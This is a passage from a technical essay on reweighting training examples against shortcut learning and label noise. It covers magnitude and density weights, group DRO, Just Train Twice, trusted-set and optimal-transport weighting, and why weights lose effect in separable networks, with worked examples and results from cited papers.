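where the right-hand side is a column of ones. In each row, an example's own weight plus its neighbors' weights, each multiplied by the neighbor's similarity, must add up to 1. The sum of all the weights is the magnitude.

Take three points, two of them 0.1 apart and the third at a distance of 5 from both. The similarities are exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and exp(−5) = 0.0067. By symmetry the close pair have the same weight a, and the third point has some weight c, so the equations are

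1.905a + 0.0067c = 1

0.0135a + c = 1

The solution is a ≈ 0.52 and c ≈ 0.99, so the two near-duplicates together get about as much weight as the distant point. The magnitude is about 2.04, which means the set effectively has about two distinct points. If the close pair were exactly identical, the equations would determine only the sum of their weights, and the designer would have to merge them before solving.

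This is close to inverse-density weighting. Dividing 1 by each row's sum of similarities, a simple density estimate, gives 0.523, 0.523 and 0.987. *Weighting vectors for machine learning* (Bunch, Kline and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two kinds of weight converge as the points move apart. But its error bound is small only when the points are all so far apart that every weight is close to 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the approximation works for near-duplicates. The approximation is still attractive because solving the equations exactly for a million examples involves a matrix with a trillion entries.

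The two schemes differ more at the edges of the data. For five points in a row, spaced 0.5 apart, the magnitude weights are 0.62 for the two end points and 0.24 for the three in the middle. An end point has neighbors on only one side, so more of its total has to come from its own weight. *Practical applications of metric space magnitude and weighting vectors* (Bunch, Dickinson and colleagues, 2020) uses the weights to detect boundaries and outliers. This is a concern for training, because the examples with the highest weights are the ones an outlier detector would flag for inspection.

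Mislabelled examples can gain weight in the same way if the designer calculates weights separately for each class, because a photograph with the wrong label is likely to lie far from the rest of its supposed class. In a clump of 100 near-identical landbirds, each would get a weight of about 0.01, while a stray waterbird labelled as a landbird would get a weight close to 1, as much as the whole clump. Inverse-density weights have the same problem, and a cap limits it. If the designer calculates weights from the inputs alone, labels have no effect, so a mislabelled image in a crowded area gets a low weight like its neighbors.

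Magnitude weights can be negative. If four points are at the corners of a square and a fifth is at the center, 0.1 from each corner, the corners get weights of 0.34 and the center gets −0.23, because the corners alone would bring the center's total to more than 1. A negative weight in a training loss would push the model to do worse on that example, so the designer has to set it to zero or change the scale. If all the distances in the square are ten times as large, the corners get 0.59 and the center 0.14. At very large scales every weight approaches 1, which is ERM. The unit of distance is therefore a setting to tune, and it affects both the signs and the sizes of the weights.

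### Why none of these is the natural choice

The density of the data depends on the coordinates used to describe them, so weights based on density can be less objective than they look. Suppose the birds in a set of photographs have widths spread evenly between 1 and 3 units. If the birds are measured by width, the density is constant and every photograph has the same inverse-density weight. If the same birds are measured by area, which is proportional to the square of the width, the density is higher for the small birds. The inverse-density weight is then proportional to width, so the largest bird counts three times as much as the smallest.

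The earlier importance weights don't depend on the choice of coordinates. If the target is a particular distribution of photographs, changing coordinates rescales q and p by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A uniform target, however, means a different distribution of photographs in each coordinate system. For any smooth distribution, there are coordinates in which the existing data are already uniform and need no weights. Magnitude weights also depend on the coordinates, although Bunch and colleagues note that they stay the same under maps that preserve distances, such as rotations. Exact duplicates remain duplicates in any embedding, so the case for removing them is stronger than the case for making the data uniform.

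Whether cluster-based weights help a model learn the intended concept depends mainly on what the embedding separates. The table shows what would happen in Waterbirds if every cluster had equal total weight and the clusters followed the background, the bird, or both.

| Group | Training data | Clusters follow background | Clusters follow bird | Clusters follow both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 25% |
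| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 7.4% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 42.6% | 47.5% | 25% |

If the embedding encodes only the background, which is the shortcut, cluster balancing makes land and water equally common, but a land background still predicts a landbird as strongly as before. Waterbirds on land, the rarest group, lose a third of their weight. If the embedding encodes only the bird, the weights depend only on the label, so the link between bird and background also remains. Balancing removes the link only if the clusters separate all four combinations of bird and background.

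Clustering within each class changes this. If the designer splits the landbirds from the waterbirds and then clusters each class by background, the clusters are the four groups. This method needs an embedding that encodes the shortcut, so a shortcut that does harm when the weights ignore the labels can be useful when the weights take them into account.

The embedding may also have lost the relevant feature. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) show in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several popular self-supervised methods favor features that divide the data into groups of roughly equal size. These methods train a network on unlabelled images, for example by teaching it to give two altered versions of an image similar embeddings. In one test, the researchers pasted a handwritten digit onto the corner of each image, making some digits much more common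 than others. With the usual preference for equal groups, the embedding discarded the digit, and an image's nearest neighbors showed different digits. When they changed the preference to match the uneven digit frequencies, the neighbors showed the same digit. Reweighting is supposed to help with rare attributes, but standard embeddings may remove them before anyone measures a distance.

### Weighting by local label variation

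The uniform target also doesn't depend on where the label changes. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the correct output is f(x), and a model predicts the output of the nearest training example. With n examples of density p(x), the nearest one to x is about 1/(n·p(x)) away, so the error is about |f′(x)|/(n·p(x)), where f′ is the slope of f. The density that minimizes the average error over the line is proportional to √|f′(x)|, so a region where the output changes four times as fast should have twice the density. Uniform data are best for this model only if the output changes equally fast everywhere. A designer can use this calculation to decide where to collect examples, but weighting existing examples is an imperfect substitute for collecting new ones because it doesn't bring the nearest example any closer.

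For a classifier, a simple measure of local label variation is v_i, the share of example i's k nearest neighbors that have a different label. The weight could be

w_i = 1 + λv_i

where λ sets how strongly to favor the places where labels mix. The support vector machine, a classifier that relies mainly on the examples closest to its decision boundary, has a similar emphasis. In an illustration by Bunch and colleagues, the points with the largest coefficients in a two-class machine are the ones nearest to the opposite class.

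In Waterbirds, these weights would depend on the embedding in the opposite way from cluster balancing. If the embedding mostly encodes the background, a waterbird on land has landbirds for neighbors, so its v is close to 1 and it gets a high weight without anyone labelling the background. If the embedding encodes the bird, the same image has other waterbirds for neighbors and gets no extra weight. A mislabelled image has a high v under both embeddings, and under the background embedding it looks like a minority example. Blurred images near the boundary between classes also have a high v. So someone would need to look at the highest-weighted examples before training on them, or at least keep λ small.

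### Evidence from training

Most experiments with these ideas test whether balanced data produce better general-purpose features, not whether a model avoids a shortcut. The results are mixed even for general-purpose features.

Assran and colleagues tested balancing on iNat18, a collection of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. They used class labels instead of distances, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of an embedding. They trained one network on randomly drawn images and another on images drawn by inverse-square-root class frequency, then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its features. Accuracy on iNat18 was 29.1% with random sampling and 23.4% with balancing, which also did worse on four of the other five tasks. Their explanation is that the balanced network trained repeatedly on the few images of rare species and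 on fewer distinct images overall. It isn't certain how strong the balancing was, because the paper's formula describes a moderate scheme, with a class's probability proportional to the square root of its size, while its wording describes a more aggressive one that would draw the rarest species most often.

Results were better in the pathology study. Chen and colleagues started with 350 million small image tiles from cancerous and healthy tissue, clustered them into a four-level tree with 62 clusters at the top, and selected a balanced 10%. They trained the same large network for 170,000 steps on the full collection and, separately, on the selected tiles. They also tried stratified batches, each containing equal numbers of tiles from the 62 clusters.

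| Training data | Batches | Average accuracy, 8 region-level tasks | Average AUC, 9 slide-level tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | Random | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Balanced 10% | Random | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Balanced 10% | Stratified | 82.0 | 83.3 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The selection alone didn't help. Two parts of the data held about two-thirds of the tiles, and the smallest clusters ran out during sampling, so the selected 10% was still uneven. Stratified batches corrected this by repeating tiles from small clusters. Chen and colleagues didn't train on the full collection with stratified batches, so it's unclear whether discarding 90% of the tiles helped.

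With stratified batches, groups based on expert labels for tissue and cancer type scored 80.8 and 82.8, a little below the tree. The clusters matched measured cell properties only weakly, and cell color and spatial arrangement explained the most. Color in tissue images can depend on how a laboratory stains its slides, so balancing the data across these clusters might partly balance laboratories instead of biology.

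A random subset of the same size is an important comparison, and Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, include one. Self-distillation trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different views of an image. From a pool of 51 million satellite images, they selected 750,000 in four ways:

- at random
- by the hierarchical method of Vo and colleagues
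- by DASSOT, which here gave each cluster of size n a quota proportional to n^0.7 and then picked dissimilar images within it
- by NIQE, a score of image quality

They measured average accuracy on six satellite-image tasks with the network frozen, using either the nearest neighbors of each test image or a logistic regression. The column headings give the number of images shown to the network during training, counting repeats.

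| Training images | Neighbors, 50 million | Neighbors, 100 million | Regression, 50 million | Regression, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 90.15 | 89.76 | 91.27 | 93.13 |
| Random | 92.02 | 92.51 | 93.09 | 93.83 |
| Hierarchical | 91.87 | 92.57 | 92.44 | 92.98 |
| DASSOT | 92.02 | 92.79 | 92.09 | 93.08 |
| NIQE | 92.16 | 92.36 | 93.00 | 93.71 |

At 50 million images, the hierarchical method gains 1.7 points over the full pool, and a random subset gains 1.9. The random subset has the same uneven density as the pool, apart from chance, so most of the benefit on these data seems to come from repeating a smaller set rather than from balancing it. DASSOT has a small lead on the nearest-neighbor measure at 100 million images and above, but with logistic regression the random subset beats both cluster-based methods at every budget from 20 million to 400 million. Each result comes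 from a single training run, so the smaller gaps could be noise. A smaller set also doesn't always help. On ImageNet, a varied collection of everyday objects, training on a random half of the images lowered nearest-neighbor accuracy by 4.65 points at 100 million.

Loukas and colleagues tested geometry-based weights under changed test conditions. They fitted a density model to a pretrained network's embeddings and used capped inverse-density weights while fine-tuning the network. The iWildCam task is to identify animals in photographs from cameras that were not in the training set. ERM had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall for each species) of 31.0, and the basic weights scored 31.5. Compressing the embeddings and then estimating a separate density for each label raised the score to 35.5, with a standard deviation of about one point across three runs. The paper also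 reports accuracies, but each of the four weighted versions has the same accuracy on familiar and new cameras, which suggests a copying error, so the F1 scores are a safer guide. On PovertyMap, which predicts wealth from satellite images of unfamiliar countries, the weights made little difference. Many of the test images lay outside the region the training data covered. On some other datasets, the density model fitted so badly that none of these changes helped.

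Loukas and colleagues also ran one test with a deliberate shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, the color of a handwritten digit agrees with its label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. ERM scored 10.0% on the test, about what a model that followed only the color would score. The compressed, label-specific weights scored 10.8%. They then chose among training configurations by how little the network had moved from its pretrained parameters, instead of by validation accuracy on data that contained the same shortcut. With this rule, ERM scored 11.0% and the weighted version scored 37.0% ± 10.7. Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so even the best model was still mostly following the color.

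## Choosing weights from the model's errors or a small trusted set

Distance-based weights don't depend on the model's losses, which can reveal groups that nobody has labelled. A bird classifier that relies on the background has a low loss on ducks on water and a high loss on ducks on land, so giving more weight to high-loss images also gives more weight to minority groups such as ducks on land. But mislabelled images also have high losses, so they gain weight too.

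### Exponential weights

Suppose the designer doesn't know the target distribution but expects it to be fairly close to the training distribution p. A cautious approach is to prepare for the worst case. For the current model, find the reweighting q of the training examples that makes the expected loss as high as possible, with a penalty for moving away from p:

maximize Σ qᵢℓᵢ − τ KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

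Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they become more different. τ sets the size of the penalty.

The qᵢ have to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one example to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to every qᵢ must have the same value λ:

ℓᵢ − τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − τ = λ

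Solving for qᵢ gives pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) times a factor that is the same for every example. That factor only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)

With τ = 1, examples with losses of 2.3 and 0.1 get weights in the ratio exp(2.2), or about 9 to 1. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With that loss, the model gives the two recorded labels probabilities of about 10% and 90%, and the weight at τ = 1 is one divided by the probability.

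Putting this q back into the objective gives a worst-case loss of τ log Σ pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ). When τ is large, this is roughly the average loss plus 1/(2τ) times the variance of the losses, so the method penalizes a model for doing much worse on some examples than on others. As τ approaches zero, the worst-case loss approaches the highest loss on any example. Its gradient is the q-weighted average of the examples' gradients, so training can alternate between recalculating the weights and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss.

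### Re-weighted gradient descent and focal loss

Re-weighted gradient descent applies this rule within each small batch. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) multiply each example's gradient by exp(γ min(ℓ, c)), where ℓ is the example's loss, c is a cap on that loss, and γ corresponds to 1/τ. They set γ to 1/(c + 1), so the largest possible weight is less than e (about 2.7) times the smallest.

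Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, multiplies the usual loss by (1 − π)^k, where π is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label and k is often 2. The table compares the multipliers, and only the ratios within a column matter.

| Probability of recorded label | Loss | Exponential, τ = 1 | Re-weighted gradient descent, c = 1 | Focal loss, k = 2 |
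|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 1.65 | 0.98 |

Focal loss mostly reduces the weight of easy examples and gives all the very hard ones about the same weight, whereas uncapped exponential weights keep growing as examples get harder. The focal multiplier changes with the model, which adds a term to the gradient, so its effect in training differs somewhat from these figures. All three rules need only the class labels already in the training set.

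Kumar and colleagues also derived weights from other divergences. One gives weights that rise linearly with the loss, and another gives weights that rise faster than exponentially. Both did better than ERM, but not as well as the exponential rule. On ImageNet, the exponential rule with a cap raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 78.4% to 79.1%. Without the cap, the best accuracy was about one point lower, which is no better than ERM. On a version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) where the most common class was 100 times as large as the rarest, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.7%. These modest gains in average accuracy are little evidence about whether a model gives up a shortcut.

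### Group DRO

If the designer knows the groups, the worst case can range over groups instead of individual examples. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the model whose highest average loss on any group is as low as possible. Sagawa and colleagues train it by keeping a weight q_g for each group, initially equal, and repeating these steps:

1. Draw a group g at random and an example from it.
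2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum.
4. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by q_g.

This is the same exponential rule, except that losses accumulate over time. Suppose one group's loss stays at 2.3, another's stays at 0.1, and η is 0.01. After 100 updates of each, their weights are in the ratio exp(2.2), or about 9 to 1. In practice, the first group's loss falls as its weight rises, and weight shifts to whichever group now has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

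Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model makes predictions without them. Unlike weights based on group counts, it can adjust to how hard each group is. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with sampling every group equally often, tuning both on worst-group accuracy. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%). The difference was largest on MultiNLI, where group DRO scored 77.7% and equal sampling 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. Equal sampling seems to have fitted the rare group at the expense of the others. All of these results depend on regularization that keeps the model from fitting every training example.

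A low training loss on 56 images is also weaker evidence that a model will do well on new images than a low loss on 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. In one set of experiments, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

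Group DRO can have a solution that no fixed weighting would produce. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, which have a single valley, some fixed weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, but this can fail for neural networks. In their counterexample, with two data points and one parameter, a compromise solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Under every fixed weighting, though, a solution that fits one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other has a lower weighted average loss than the compromise.

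### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes as a substitute. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), and collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
2. Train a second model on a dataset that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.

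The first stage has to stop early, because a network trained to the end would make no mistakes on the training data and the error set E would be empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and stopping much earlier or later lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from Liu and colleagues. They tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, which is partly why ERM does better on Waterbirds here than in the earlier figures. CVaR DRO, a related method, trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest current losses.

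| Method | Group labels in training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes about three-quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but it lowers average accuracy (on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%). It works even though the error set, E, only roughly matches the groups. On Waterbirds, E contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these images made up only 19.1% of E. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that E had about 257 images, including roughly 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water.

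More than half of the error set therefore came from a majority group, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. These images still helped, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But swapping every image in E for a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the first model seems to help through the mixture of groups it selects rather than the particular images.

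The method also relies on group labels in the validation set for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it without them, using average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM results in the table. A small number of labels can be enough. With 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the usual set, Waterbirds accuracy was still 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%. Someone still has to know what the shortcut is to label the images.

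A fixed error set also worked better than a frequently updated one. Recomputing the set every 10 epochs from the second model's mistakes gave 77.1% on Waterbirds, while doing so every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. The problem is worse in CVaR DRO, whose high-loss set kept changing during training and at some points included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land.

However, a fixed set of examples chosen using a separate model may not match the mistakes the final model would make. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *ProME* and instead divide the training data using a checkpoint of the model they are training. Examples relatively close to the average features of the wrong class go into one half, and the rest go into the other. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% across their benchmarks, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.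 Part of that gain may come from refitting the final layer on group-labelled validation data, and they took the baseline results from other papers.

### Learning weights from a trusted set

Just Train Twice uses its small labelled set only to choose settings, but such a set can also determine every weight. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) assume a small trusted set whose labels are correct and whose mixture of examples matches the target. The best weights are those that give the trained model the lowest loss on this set. Finding them exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate set of weights, so Ren and colleagues look only one training step ahead.

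Let gᵢ be the gradient of training example i's loss and g_v the gradient of the average loss on the trusted set. A small step of size α on example i alone changes the trusted loss by about −α gᵢ · g_v. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example lowers the trusted loss as well. The weights are

wᵢ ∝ max(0, gᵢ · g_v)

scaled to add up to 1 in each batch. For example, if g_v is (2, 1) and three training examples have gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), the products are 3, 1 and −2, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third example gets no weight because learning from it would make the model worse on the trusted set.

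The calculation takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Ren and colleagues tested it on 5,000 handwritten 4s and 9s, with a trusted set of five of each. When 9s outnumbered 4s by 200 to 1, the error rate rose by only about two points, much less than with inverse-frequency weights or balanced sampling. But the trusted set has to be free of the shortcut. If nearly all of its waterbirds are on water, examples that teach the model to use the background will have gradients that agree with g_v.

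Meta-Weight-Net, which Shu and colleagues published in 2019, also uses a trusted set, but it learns a weighting rule instead of separate weights for each batch. A small network takes an example's loss as input and outputs its weight, and the trusted set determines whether the weight rises or falls with the loss. This is more flexible than fixing an exponential rule in advance. But the weight depends only on the loss, so the rule can't distinguish a rare image from a mislabelled one with the same loss.

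Influence functions estimate how the fully trained parameters, rather than the parameters after one step, would change if example i had slightly more weight. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, the parameters change by −H⁻¹gᵢ per unit of weight, and the loss on the trusted set changes by −g_v · H⁻¹gᵢ. This is Ren and colleagues' product, corrected for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Inverting H is impractical for a whole network but much easier for a single layer.

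*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a held-out set with group labels as the target and adjusts the weights of the other examples over several rounds. Minority groups generally gained weight, while majority groups such as landbirds on land lost it. Total weight differed between groups, and examples within a group got quite different weights. The highest-weighted examples tended to be the same from run to run, so their high weights are less likely to be due to chance.

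### Weights from optimal transport

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid the model's losses altogether. They compare the training data with a reference distribution, built from validation images with correct class and group labels. The reference gives most or all of its weight to the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. The method then works as follows:

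1. Compute an embedding of every image with a pretrained network.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference, where the cost of moving one image to another is their squared distance.
3. For each training image, calculate f, the rate at which the total cost changes as the image's share of the training data grows.
4. Give the image a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), and train once with ERM on the weighted data.

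An image has a high f if it is far from the reference images or in a crowded region where the nearby reference images are already taken. The formula in the last step is the exponential rule with its sign reversed, because here the designer chooses weights to minimize the total of f instead of maximizing the loss.

On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. Weights also varied within groups. For example, a waterbird whose background showed both water and land got more weight than one on open water.

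Optimal transport reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments. In the same comparison, group DRO scored 90.6%, 89.3% and 69.0% with group labels for the whole training set, and Just Train Twice scored 83.8%, 81.5% and 69.3%. Four other methods did better than optimal transport on CivilComments, and the best of them scored 72.9% without group labels for the training set. On a colored-digit task in which a quarter of the labels are wrong, optimal transport scored 72.5%, group DRO 73.1% and ERM 3.4%. With the original labels, optimal transport does about as well as group DRO while needing far fewer group labels. Its advantage is larger when more labels are wrong.

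### Hard examples and wrong labels

An example may have a high loss because it is rare, hard or mislabeled, and these cases call for different weights. Ren and colleagues point out that methods for noisy labels favor low-loss examples, which are more likely to be labeled correctly, while methods for imbalanced data favor high-loss examples because they are more likely to be rare. When the data are both noisy and imbalanced, neither rule is reliable. They argue that the problem isn't well defined without an unbiased set to judge the results against.

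The confusion gets worse as the model improves. Once it can recognize birds by their bodies, its loss falls on waterbirds on land and rises on landbirds labelled as waterbirds. If it gives the recorded label a probability of 50% for a waterbird on land and 1% for a mislabelled landbird, exponential weighting with τ = 1 gives them weights of 2 and 100.

Group labels don't solve the problem if they depend on the recorded class. Suppose 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were flipped at random. About 350 landbirds on land would then be labelled as waterbirds, and about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land would keep their correct label. If the images were grouped by recorded label and background, 87% of the "waterbirds on land" group would be landbirds, and group DRO would give this group extra weight as long as its loss stayed high.

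Jo and colleagues tested how much random label flips affect worst-group accuracy. The table shows the results; guessing between the two labels would score 50%. Automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to high-loss examples when refitting the final layer. The nearest-neighbor method first corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones, then refits that layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% flipped | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% flipped | 10% | 30% |
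|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| Nearest-neighbor correction | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Optimal transport | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

The two loss-based methods fall to near chance on Waterbirds. Optimal transport still works because a landbird labelled as a waterbird is usually far from the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. Correcting labels by their neighbors works less well and fails when the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, this method scored 7.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.3% for optimal transport.

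Optimal transport needs a validation set with correct labels and examples of every group that matters. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing. The embedding also has to encode the bird, because background alone doesn't distinguish a landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird from the reference waterbirds.

A simpler reply is to cap the weights so that no mislabelled example can dominate. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Capped weights reached 90.7% accuracy. TERM, which uses exponential weights without a cap, averaged 58.7% with a standard deviation of 40 points, so some of its runs failed completely. ERM, which weights all examples equally, scored 76.8%. The cap can't explain why capped weights beat ERM, because they still give mislabelled examples at least as much weight as correct ones. Two of the same researchers,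 Kumar and Suggala (2023), had warned in an earlier post, *Re-weighted gradient descent via distributionally robust optimization*, that the method may not help when many training labels are wrong, and suggested removing outliers first.

A trusted set identifies mislabelled examples more directly, because they tend to pull the model away from the trusted examples and so get a weight of zero. Ren and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and provided 1,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. Weighting examples by how well their gradients aligned with the trusted set's gradient raised accuracy to 86.9%, from 68.0% with ordinary training. However, random weights, redrawn at every step, reached 86.1% without using the trusted images, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which examples got the weight. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights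 act as a strong regularizer.

Their second test is better evidence that the choice of examples matters. They moved 40% of the labels into a single class, which made the data noisy and imbalanced, and provided 10 correctly labeled images per class. Random weights scored 69.5% and gradient alignment scored 86.7%. Ordinary training that stopped early and then continued on the trusted images scored 85.2%, so this simpler method is worth trying first when a trusted set is available. The gap between the two was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Gradient alignment scored 59.3% there, and the simpler method scored 55.2%.

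### Fragile predictions

Nilesh Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, groups training images by whether a trained network's predictions change when the images are blurred, which requires no trusted set or group labels. If the network uses the background for most birds and memorizes the exceptions, its loss is close to zero on both by the end of training, but its predictions for the exceptions should be easier to change. Kumar blurs each image enough to remove fine detail, then splits each of the two classes into images whose predicted class changes and images whose predicted class doesn't. He trains a new model with the four groups equally represented.

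On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of images in the two majority groups. Because the majority groups are much larger, 293 of the 462 flagged images came from them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%, and the same procedure reached 85.8% when it used the true groups.

The flagging rates also explain why the two minority groups gained by different amounts. They imply that waterbirds on land rose from 1.2% of the training draws to about 13%, while landbirds on water rose only from 3.8% to about 9%, because they shared their group with many flagged landbirds on land. Test accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land and by 3.2 points for landbirds on water.

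This is a promising result from a very small study, with one dataset and one random seed. Kumar didn't vary the amount of blur or run the other methods under matched conditions. He also didn't test the method on data with wrong labels, and such labels could be a serious problem for it. A network has to memorize mislabelled images too, so by the same reasoning its predictions on them should be fragile, and the method would give those images extra weight.

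## Why weights lose their effect in networks that fit every example

Every scheme described so far multiplies each example's loss by a weight. If a network can fit all of its training data and trains for long enough, these weights often stop mattering, because the model's parameters keep growing while the weights stay the same size. The zero error count in the earlier bird example is only part of the reason. Networks train on a smooth loss that never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep scaling the gradients throughout training.

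### A weight is a fixed shift in the score

Take a linear classifier with parameters θ and labels y of +1 or −1. An example's score is s = y(θ·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss is exp(−s), and the more common logistic loss is almost identical once s is large. Multiplying the exponential loss by a weight w gives

w exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln w))

An example with weight w therefore needs a score ln w higher than an unweighted example to reach the same loss. For w = 256, the difference is 5.5.

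How much this moves the decision boundary depends on the norm of θ. We can write θ as Ru, where R is the norm and u is a unit vector. The direction u determines the boundary, and R only scales the scores. An example's margin is y(u·x), its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. Its score is R times its margin, so an extra score of ln w is an extra margin of (ln w)/R. With w = 256, this is 0.55 when R is 10 and 0.055 when R is 100.

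R keeps growing if the data are separable, meaning some boundary puts every training example on the correct side. Once training reaches such a boundary, doubling θ doubles every score and lowers every loss. No finite θ minimizes the loss, so gradient descent keeps lengthening θ, and the fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less.

### The maximum-margin boundary

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which boundary the model ends up with. With exponential loss, each example pulls θ towards classifying it more confidently, with a strength of w exp(−Rm), where w is its weight and m is its margin. Suppose example A has a margin of 1 and a weight of 256, and example B has a margin of 0.9 and a weight of 1. When R is 10, A pulls 94 times as hard as B. When R is 55, they pull about equally. When R is 100, B pulls 86 times as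 hard as A, because B is slightly closer to the boundary.

In the end, only the examples closest to the boundary have any influence. These are the support vectors, and they push the boundary away until it has the largest possible margin:

maximize minᵢ yᵢ(u·xᵢ) over all u of length 1

The formula for the maximum-margin boundary doesn't include the example weights. The boundary depends only on where the points lie, so adding a thousand copies of a point wouldn't move it.

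Soudry and colleagues proved that, with the unweighted loss, θ after t steps equals θ̂ ln t plus a remainder, where θ̂ points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that the direction of θ has the same limit for any fixed weights between 1/M and M, however large M is. The weights can change the speed of convergence, which in their bound is faster when the weights are concentrated on the support vectors.

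Both results need conditions that real training may not meet. The loss has to fall roughly exponentially at high scores. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that losses with much heavier tails lead to a boundary other than the maximum-margin one, so changing the loss is one way to keep the weights relevant. The optimizer also matters. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, the popular Adam optimizer fitted all the data but did not reach the maximum-margin boundary.

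The data also have to be separable for the weights to lose their effect. Xu and colleagues show that if the data aren't separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that handles the inseparable examples, much as they did for the straight line fitted to a curve.

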